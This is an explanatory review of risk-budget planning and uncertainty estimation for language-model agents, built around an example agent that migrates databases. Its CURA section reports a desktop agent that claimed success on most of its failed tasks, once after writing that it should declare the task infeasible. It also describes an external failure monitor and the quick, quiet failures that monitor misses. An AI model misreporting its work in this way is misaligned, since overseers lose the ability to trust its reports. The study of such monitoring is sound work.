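An agent that works indefinitely can't give every step the same allowance, since any fixed amount will eventually add up to more than 1 percent. Its allowances have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay within the budget. For example, it could allow step k a risk of

1% / [k × (k + 1)]

The first step then gets 0.5 percent, the second 0.17 percent and the third 0.083 percent. The first n steps together get n/(n + 1) of 1 percent, so the total never reaches 1 percent. Halving the allowance at every step also works but leaves much less for later steps. Step 20 would get about a millionth of a percent, compared with 0.0024 percent in the first series. Allowing 1/k percent at step k doesn't work, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound.

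Even under the first series, the agent may take a risk of only about 1 in 100 million at step 1,000. If every deletion carries some risk that no check can remove, the agent must eventually stop deleting databases or exceed its budget. The company could give it a new budget every year, but the total risk would then grow over the years.

### Epsilon-safe planning

A plan can tolerate a risky step if it includes a way to recover. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) describes planners that produce *conditional plans*, which have a separate branch for each way an action could turn out. The user chooses ε, the acceptable chance of failure, and the planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The planner can save effort by leaving unlikely branches unfinished, as an agent does by settling a premise, but it keeps track of how much probability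 it has ignored.

In the simpler version, the planner assumes that the outcomes of different actions are independent. It multiplies the probabilities along each branch and adds up the branches that reach the goal. Goldman and Boddy use an example to show how this can fail. A skier plans to drive to one resort, and to try another if the first road is closed. There is a 10 percent chance of a blizzard. Each road is open with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, or 0.909 overall. If the roads were independent, at least one would be open with probability 0.992. But a blizzard usually closes both, so the true probability is 0.919, and the second road adds less than one percentage point. With ε at 0.05, the simpler planner would accept this plan, even though its 0.081 probability of failure is more than the user allowed.

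Assuming that failures are independent is more dangerous for alternatives than for steps that must all succeed. Necessary steps are safer if they tend to fail together, as the files in a single transfer do, but alternatives are less safe. Like the skier's second road, a backup of the database on the same server as the original could be lost to the same failure.

The planner can allow for the blizzard by adding it to its description of the world and using two versions of each action, one for a blizzard and one for clear weather. This becomes unwieldy when there are many such dependencies, and it doesn't work for causes the agent can't observe. The fuller version of epsilon-safe planning builds a Bayesian network alongside the plan and uses it to calculate the probability of each branch. It also rules out plans in which the skier keeps listening to new forecasts after a bad one until the weather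 sounds better.

Goldman and Boddy's fuller planner still assumes that the agent sees the outcome of every action and that its observations are never wrong. They think a trucking company can expect to know whether a truck has arrived, but a robot with inexact sensors can't expect to know its surroundings that well.

### Limiting risk in belief space

The migration agent's search for orders can return misleading results, so the agent needs a planner that limits risk while allowing for unreliable observations. In a *chance-constrained* POMDP, the designer marks some states as failures and sets a limit on the *execution risk*, the probability of entering any of them before the horizon. The planner maximizes expected utility within that limit.

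Khonji and Khalifa give the example of a robot on a small grid. Its quicker route has two points where it may slip into a fire, each with a probability of 0.1, so the execution risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the risk limit is 0.2 and the robot has 5.5 seconds, it takes this route and collects 81 points on average. If the limit is 0.1, it can't take this route, and it collects only 9 points on the slower path through mud.

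Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) presented RAO\*, a planner for such problems. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes how it can plan for self-driving cars. RAO\* builds a graph of belief states outward from the present one. For each branch, it makes optimistic estimates of the utility still available and the risk still to come. It uses the utility estimate to decide where to search next. If the risk estimate is already over the limit, no way of completing the branch can be safe enough, so RAO\* discards it.

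Suppose the migration agent can accept at most a 1 percent chance of migrating a live database without a backup. Migrating at once has a 2 percent risk, so the planner rejects it. The agent could instead search for orders, migrate if it finds none, and make a backup if it finds one. This plan fails only if the database is live and the search misses its orders. The probability of that is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percent, so the planner can accept the plan. This planner considers both possible results of the search, unlike the one that counted only the most likely observation.

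Santana and colleagues say that RAO\* finds optimal plans, but Khonji and Khalifa say its plans can fall arbitrarily far short of the best one. *Vulcan* (2018) points out that good estimates are hard to make for an unfamiliar environment, and that in the worst case the program must examine every possible plan. Stopping the search early is also dangerous, because the program's estimates of risk are optimistic until it finishes.

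Sometimes the danger lies in the total loss over a plan rather than in any single state. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) considers limits on the result of a whole run. For example, a gambler may want to keep losses below a set amount with probability 0.9. A company that can tolerate losing a few hours of work, but not 500, could limit its agent in the same way.

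### A limit for the whole plan or for each step?

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that a limit on the whole plan becomes harder to meet as the horizon grows. If a robot must have at least a 0.9 probability of avoiding collisions throughout its plan, each step must be safe with a probability of about 0.949 in a two-step plan and 0.995 in a twenty-step plan. If the horizon is long enough, no plan may meet the limit. They propose limiting the risk in each future belief state instead, with the same limit at any horizon. But the total risk can then grow, as ignored risks do. The right-hand column assumes that the failures are independent.

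| Steps | Equal share of a 1% limit on the whole plan | Total risk if every step takes a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 99.996% |

The whole-plan limit is harder to meet as a plan gets longer, because a longer plan has more chances to fail. A company that can't accept losing a live database needs that limit, and if no plan meets it, the company has to shorten the task or find better checks. A limit on each step is enough when the agent can recover from a failure before it matters.

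Zhitnikov and Indelman have a better argument, which is that an action can be safe enough on average but leave the robot in danger after some observations. Suppose an action can lead to three equally likely observations, after which the probability that the robot is safe is 0.1, 1 and 1. The average is 0.7, so the action meets a limit of 0.7, but after the first observation the robot has a 0.9 probability of being in danger. Similarly, if the migration agent searched for orders and then migrated regardless of the result, the average probability that it was migrating a test copy would be 0.98, but after finding an order its credence would be only 0.73. RAO\* reduces this problem by applying the limit again from each later belief state in which the agent still has to act. Zhitnikov and Indelman check every belief state separately.

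The researchers compared the two approaches in 50 trials each, using a simulated robot that had to pass an obstacle to reach a goal. With limits of 0.9 and a planner that looked one step ahead, the robot hit the obstacle in 2 trials under their rule and 19 under the averaged one. When the planner looked two steps ahead, it hit the obstacle in 5 and 7 trials, respectively. They also tried loosening the whole-plan limit for longer horizons, to offset the growing strictness they had objected to. With a limit of 0.7, this increased collisions from 13 to 24, so the strictness had been preventing collisions.

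Replanning can undermine even a limit on the risk of the whole plan. If the planner resets a 1 percent limit after every safe step, it can take the full 1 percent risk on the next one, so the total risk grows as it would with a limit of 1 percent per step. To stay within the original limit, the planner has to record how much risk it has already taken and plan the remaining steps with what is left.

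### What these methods need to know

All these methods depend on accurate probabilities. Ono and colleagues calculate how far a vehicle should stay from an obstacle by assuming that its errors follow a normal distribution. For a risk of 0.01 percent per step, the margin is 3.72 standard deviations. If the real errors are 25 percent larger than the model assumes, that margin is only 2.98 standard deviations and the risk is about 0.15 percent, almost 15 times the intended level. Over 100 independent steps, a plan with a risk limit of 1 percent would then have a total risk of about 14 percent.

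The same modelling error would only triple the risk of a single step with an allowance of 1 percent. Dividing a budget among many steps makes a plan more sensitive to a wrong model, because each step depends on the estimated probability of a much rarer event. Such estimates are also harder to test. A tester needs about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that a risk is below 1 percent, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.01 percent.

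A planner can set the safety margin at each step from recorded errors instead of an assumed distribution. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) does this and compares different ways of dividing the same total risk budget across the steps. Allowing more risk at later steps led to violations of the true limit 1.74 percent of the time on average. Allowing more at earlier steps reduced this to 0.25 percent, but the planner then had to use control inputs about a third smaller. Recorded errors are a good guide only while conditions stay similar to those in which they were recorded.

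The model also has to include what could go wrong. The migration agent's model has only two states, a test copy and a live database. If the accounts department uses the test copy for its monthly reports, deleting it would do harm, but the planner would count that risk as zero. Zhitnikov and Indelman's robot had a map of the obstacle and exact descriptions of how its movements and sensors could err. An agent working on a company's servers for the first time has nothing comparable, and may have only a language model's estimates to put in the table.

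## Which methods help language-model agents keep track of uncertainty?

Using a risk budget requires knowing how likely each step is to fail. A language-model agent has to estimate this as it works, usually without a list of possible states or a record of past errors. Research on the problem was scarce before 2024 but has grown quickly since. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) sorted 120 papers on language models and agents by the kind of uncertainty they measure, how they estimate it, and where in an agent's work it arises.

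### Why confidence at each step says little about the whole run

Suppose an agent reports 90 percent confidence at every step of a ten-step task and gets 90 percent of the steps right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated at each step, but its share of flawless runs depends on how the mistakes are spread across runs. The share is 90 percent if one run in ten contains all the mistakes, about 35 percent if the mistakes are independent, and zero if every run contains exactly one.

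For two steps, the exact relation is

P(both right) = P(first right) × P(second right) + covariance

where the covariance measures how far the two steps tend to succeed or fail together. Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the simple product can be, based on how strongly the errors are correlated. They also found such correlations in real runs, as one would expect when an agent builds each step on its own earlier output.

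Multiplying the confidences for each step would give the exact probability that every step is right if each confidence assumed that all the earlier steps were right. But researchers usually judge each step on its own. An agent can carry out a step correctly even when the step rests on a false premise, for example by migrating the wrong database without an error.

Lin and colleagues therefore measure calibration at several checkpoints along a run. They tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Combining all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs. For example, suppose an agent always reports 70 percent confidence but is right 80 percent of the time early on and 60 percent later. If there are equally many early and late checkpoints, the agent looks perfectly calibrated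 on average.

### Asking the model how sure it is

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares three common ways to estimate a model's uncertainty. A program can read the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, which takes almost no extra computation, but many leading models don't provide access to them. It can run the model several times and check whether the answers agree, which takes a great deal of computation when each run has dozens of steps. It can also prompt the model to rate its confidence as a number, which takes little computation and works with any model, but there is little theory to explain why that number should be right.

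They tested the first and third methods on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5. The AUROC for predicting which runs would fail ranged from 0.468, slightly worse than chance, to 0.685. One weakness is that these scores cover only the agent's own messages. Oh and colleagues define the uncertainty of a whole run as

U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(action) + U(observation)]

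where the uncertainty of each action and observation depends on what came before. A model can be sure of every word it writes about a note in the documentation, but the note itself may be out of date.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) try to make stated confidence more useful by keeping it in memory. With each action, the agent writes down a confidence from 0 to 1 and a reason for any doubt, and the model rereads these notes at later steps. If the stated confidence falls below a threshold, usually set between 0.8 and 1, the program holds the action back, reminds the model of its stated doubt and asks for three new proposals.

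The program scores each proposed action by adding the confidences of the proposals that recommend it and dividing by three. Suppose two proposals say to search for recent orders, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and one says to migrate, with 0.95. Searching scores 0.57 and migrating 0.32, so searching ranks higher. If the highest score is below the threshold, the program gives the model the full history and tries again. With a threshold of 0.8 or more, it has to try again whenever the three proposals don't all recommend the same action, because an action recommended by only two can score at most 0.67.

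In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the average gap between final confidence and success rate was 0.306 for an ordinary agent, 0.109 for an agent that kept the notes in memory, and 0.174 for the full system, which added reflection. On a simulated shopping site, the three gaps were 0.335, 0.185 and 0.188. By this measure, the notes accounted for the improvement, and reflection did not reduce the gap further.

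A gap of 0.1 is still too large for high-stakes decisions. The migration agent needs a credence of 0.996 to skip the backup, but if its stated confidence is off by 0.1 on average, it can't reliably distinguish 0.996 from 0.98. With a reflection threshold of 0.9, an agent that reported 0.98 would go ahead without reflecting. The threshold is also the same for deleting a database as for labeling one.

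### Scoring a run from its steps

A mistake matters most to the steps that build on it, but averaging uncertainty across all the steps in a run ignores this. Two methods from 2025 try to account for it. SAUP weights each step by how far the agent's reasoning has drifted and how well that reasoning fits its observations. UProp samples whole runs and alternative decisions to separate a decision's own uncertainty from the uncertainty it inherits from earlier decisions.

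In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) object that earlier methods mostly treat a run as a simple sequence. Their method, RUPA, represents the run as a graph and scores each step.

1. Every instruction, action, tool call and result becomes a point in the graph with its own uncertainty. For the agent's text, this comes from the model's word probabilities. For a tool's reply, it comes from signs such as an error or an empty result.
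2. The program links the current step to related ones among the last few. It looks for similar text and for cue words such as "instead" and "timeout". By default, a repeated action has a strength of 0.95, an error report 0.85 and a step that merely came just before 0.35.
3. It multiplies each link's strength by a measure of how informative that kind of link is, and reduces the result by a fifth for each further step back.
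4. It takes a weighted average of the linked steps' scores, combines it with a running average of the whole history, and adds the current step's own uncertainty.

Suppose the migration agent is about to skip the backup, and its text looks confident, with an uncertainty score of 0.1. The previous step also has a score of 0.1, but the one before that, a failed attempt to read the tables, has a score of 0.9. If all kinds of link are equally informative, the failed attempt has a weight of 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68, and the previous step has a weight of 0.35, so the weighted average of their scores is 0.63. If we leave out a further term for how well the step fits the goal, the default settings raise the current step's score from 0.1 to 0.67.

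Ma and colleagues tested RUPA on customer service, command-line work and general research questions, using six open models. It had the highest average AUROC for every model, ranging from 0.577 to 0.861, but it led the best earlier method by only 0.010 to 0.048. With GPT-OSS-120B, it did no better than chance on the command-line tasks, and on customer service it scored 0.577 while UProp scored 0.716. The researchers rebuilt SAUP and UProp from their published descriptions because no official code was available.

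The links seem to help. With one model, replacing them with random links reduced average AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681, below the best earlier method's 0.694. But the formula adds each step's uncertainty to an average of earlier scores, so scores tend to rise as a run gets longer. Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, so the scores may partly reflect length, and the comparison doesn't include a simple count of steps to check this. Ma and colleagues also don't report the resources the method uses.

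RUPA's score can help pick out the riskiest runs, but it isn't a probability. An agent can't compare a score of 0.67 with a break-even threshold until somebody works out how often runs with that score fail.

### Passing on the alternatives

A risk score shows a later component that a premise may be wrong, but not what else might be true. To remedy confidence laundering, *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the first component pass on a list of possible answers, each with its probability and a set of numbers from the model's hidden states that reflect the evidence for it.

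When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probability of each answer i:

new wᵢ ∝ [(1 − α) × bᵢ + α × pᵢ] × exp(rᵢ)

Here b is the inherited probability and p is the probability based on the later evidence. The weight α sets how much p counts, and r is a learned adjustment for that answer. The program then scales the results so that they add up to 1. The network learns from labeled examples how much to change the probabilities, whereas conditionalization would derive the new probabilities from the likelihood of the evidence.

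In one case, the first component gave a probability of 0.916 to answer D of a statistics question and 0.051 to the correct answer, B. The probability of B rose to 0.769 after the second component read a derivation, and to 0.873 after a check of that derivation. Shi and colleagues chose this case afterwards to illustrate the method.

LProp gave the best answers and had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of four question sets and two small models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. Another experiment compared different kinds of handoff, using Qwen3-8B on 1,000 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The first component saw only part of each passage and got 291 questions wrong.

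| What the handoff contains | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the possible answers | 144 | 72 | 781 |
| A written summary of up to 128 tokens | 169 | 53 | 825 |
| Probabilities and hidden-state information | 182 | 51 | 840 |

This supports the earlier argument that a later component needs more than a number. But an ordinary written summary provided most of the benefit, and people can read it. On the other three sets of questions, the full method beat the summary by only two to nine correct answers.

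LProp also used fewer tokens, about 578 per yes-or-no question with Qwen3-8B, compared with 4,489 for UProp and 4,733 for the method of Zhang and colleagues. Across all eight combinations, it used 61 percent fewer tokens on average than the method of Zhang and colleagues. These figures exclude training, for which LProp needed 512 to 4,096 labeled questions per set. The method of Zhang and colleagues needs no training, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of training on similar questions.

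In the same tests, how reliable stated confidence was depended on the model. On the yes-or-no questions, the method of Zhang and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.70 with Qwen3-8B but 0.42 with Mistral-7B, which tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

LProp needs access to a model's hidden states, and a designer may have to retrain it for each new model. It also assigns probabilities only to the answers on its list, although it can keep some probability for "other". If the migration agent's list contains only "test copy" and "live database", no later evidence can lead it to conclude that the database is a test copy the accounts department relies on.

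### Writing down a belief state and checking it

An agent can also keep a written record of what it thinks is true. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PoS, a system in which the agent acts from such a record instead of rereading its whole history. For the migration, the record might contain the following.

- **The state of the world:** the database is a test copy (confidence 0.98), based on its name and an old note.
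- **The goal:** the database runs on the new server with nothing lost.
- **What the agent still needs to find out:** whether anyone has used the database recently.
- **What it still needs to do:** copy the tables.

The agent picks one open item, takes an action and drafts a new version of the record. Before it can use the draft, a second call to the same language model checks for entries that contradict one another or the evidence, and the agent then revises the draft. Like a truth maintenance system, PoS stores reasons with its entries, but it uses a language model instead of fixed rules to decide what to withdraw.

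PoS also checks whether the agent is stuck. Over the last eight updates, it calculates

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

where P is the share of open items that have stayed open, S is the share of updates without progress, and R measures how often the record returns to an earlier state. The program does this separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses the lower result. If it is 0.25 or less, the program intervenes. An agent that closes no items and makes no progress in six of the eight updates has a health of exactly 0.25. If it closes half of its items of each kind, the program won't intervene, because the lowest possible result is then 0.5.

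Luo and colleagues tested PoS with three models from 2026. The table compares the success rates of PoS with those of an ordinary agent that reads its full history.

| Tasks | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks | 63% → 89% | 81% → 94% | 93% → 97% |
| Office and data work with tools | 44% → 56% | 70% → 74% | 63% → 71% |
| Finding the cause of software faults | 24% → 39% | 37% → 51% | 32% → 50% |
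| Medical diagnosis | 39% → 45% | 49% → 55% | 47% → 52% |

PoS also beat four other ways of managing an agent's memory on every set of tasks. Much of the benefit came from checking the record. On the office and data tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded 45 percent of the time with an unchecked record, barely more than with its full history. The other two models did slightly worse with an unchecked record than with none. Checking made almost no difference in medical diagnosis, where Luo and colleagues found that many errors came from a lack of medical knowledge.

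All this checking uses many tokens. On the software faults, PoS with Qwen3.7-Plus used 1.8 million tokens per case, about five times as many as the ordinary agent. It used roughly 4.6 million tokens per correct diagnosis, compared with 1.5 million for the ordinary agent. Luo and colleagues don't report how well an ordinary agent would do with the same number of tokens, for instance by investigating each fault five times and comparing the results.

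The checker also has the same blind spots as the agent, because it is the same model. It could flag the premise that a database is unused if the record shows that it contains this morning's orders, but it is less likely to flag a plausible premise that nothing in the record contradicts.

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, a method for checking an agent's reasoning. SAVER has a model reason about a question in four styles, then selects two of the results and audits them for six kinds of fault, including circular reasoning and missing assumptions. The model then repairs only the faulty steps, and the cycle repeats up to ten times. In one example, the model had guessed an arena's capacity from similar arenas. The audit rejected this estimate, and the repair replaced it with a figure from a source.

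With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the audited reasoning averaged 0.37 faults per question, versus 1.98 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But the audit procedure that guided the repairs also counted the faults. SAVER answered 43.7 percent of the questions correctly with repairs and 44.0 percent without them, so the repairs did not improve the answers. Repairs could matter more in a long task, where later actions depend on the same reasoning, but a test that ends with one answer can't measure that. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but don't measure it.

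### Verify, ask, branch or stop

An agent that knows it is unsure can often look for more evidence. While diagnosing one software fault, an agent using PoS couldn't tell whether slow requests came from a database or from processing inside the service. At step 22, the program detected that the agent was stuck and prompted it to find evidence that would distinguish the two causes. The agent made three more unproductive attempts, then checked processor activity and later submitted the right diagnosis.

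With Qwen3.7-Plus, instructions of this kind worked better on all four sets of tasks than a general prompt to recover. This suggests that it helps to know what kind of doubt an agent has. Searching won't help if only the user has the missing information. Oh and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking agent, which should ask about dates or budget while these are unclear and book once it has the answers.

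The agent can also branch, considering several actions before it takes one. Ma and colleagues had agents propose several actions at each step and take the one with the lowest RUPA score. On command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 21.3 percent of the time with this method and 10.5 percent when it chose among the proposals at random. For MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 27.0 and 22.5 percent.

If none of this resolves the doubt, the agent can stop or hand the decision to a person. With Qwen3-8B, 83 percent of LProp's answers to the yes-or-no questions were correct. When the researchers set aside the 30 percent with the highest uncertainty, 92 percent of the rest were correct. Somebody then has to deal with the answers set aside, so this is worthwhile only if avoiding a mistake matters much more than saving a person's time.

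### Alarms that don't depend on the agent's report

An agent may also fail to report a problem it has noticed. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent based on Qwen3.7-Plus that operates a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and ended by claiming success in 64 of those failures. It never used the command for reporting failure. In one run, it wrote "I should declare the task as infeasible" and then reported that the task was done.

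Kumar and colleagues built an external alarm called CURA that doesn't ask the agent anything. At each step, it combines six signals into a score S, which is higher when the run looks less like a successful one. The signals include phrases such as "going in circles", the amount of text the model writes, and unexpected changes on the screen. CURA then updates a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

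and raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold. If S is 1.5 for ten steps in a row, W rises from 0 to 10. If S then returns to 0, W falls by 0.5 at each step. A single odd step therefore has little effect, but a long run of them adds up.

The researchers set the threshold using only successful runs. If future successes resemble the earlier ones, this guarantees with 95 percent confidence that at most a chosen share of them will trigger the alarm. With a limit of 10 percent, 6.6 percent of successful runs triggered false alarms, and CURA detected 42.3 percent of failures. Applied to all 361 tasks, these rates would mean about 30 correct alarms, 19 false alarms and 41 undetected failures.

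Using CURA to choose which tasks to pass to a stronger planning model let the system fully solve 305 tasks instead of 290. Passing on exactly the tasks that would otherwise fail would have raised this to 313. A much simpler signal, the total number of tokens the agent wrote, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.802, not significantly below CURA's 0.828. During runs, CURA caught 41 percent of failures at the 10 percent limit, compared with 34 percent for an alarm based on tokens alone.

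CURA's guarantee limits only the chance of a false alarm, which is an interruption of a run that would have succeeded. Unlike a risk budget, it does not limit the chance that a plan fails. Kumar and colleagues say that CURA is weak at detecting quick, quiet failures and "does not resolve belief-level errors". If the migration agent is sure that a live database is a test copy, it can delete the database in a few steps without writing anything that sounds like doubt.

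### Do these methods prevent harm?

These studies measure correct answers, completed tasks, calibration and how well a score predicts failure. None of them measures how much harm a method prevented, and a method that detects more failures can prevent less harm. Suppose an agent fails ten tasks. Nine failures each waste an hour, and the tenth destroys a live database and wastes 500 hours. A monitor that catches only the nine small failures detects 90 percent of the failures but saves at most nine hours, while one that catches only the tenth detects 10 percent and can save 500 hours.

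The timing of an alarm also matters. Lin and colleagues argue that an agent needs to know whether acting differently now would change the outcome, which is a separate question from how likely the run is to fail. CURA's correct alarms came a median of 31 steps before the end of a run. Such an alarm is useful if the agent is still searching for orders, but too late to save the data if the agent has already wiped the server. To measure harm avoided, an experimenter would have to record how much harm each failure caused and the last step at which somebody could still have prevented it.
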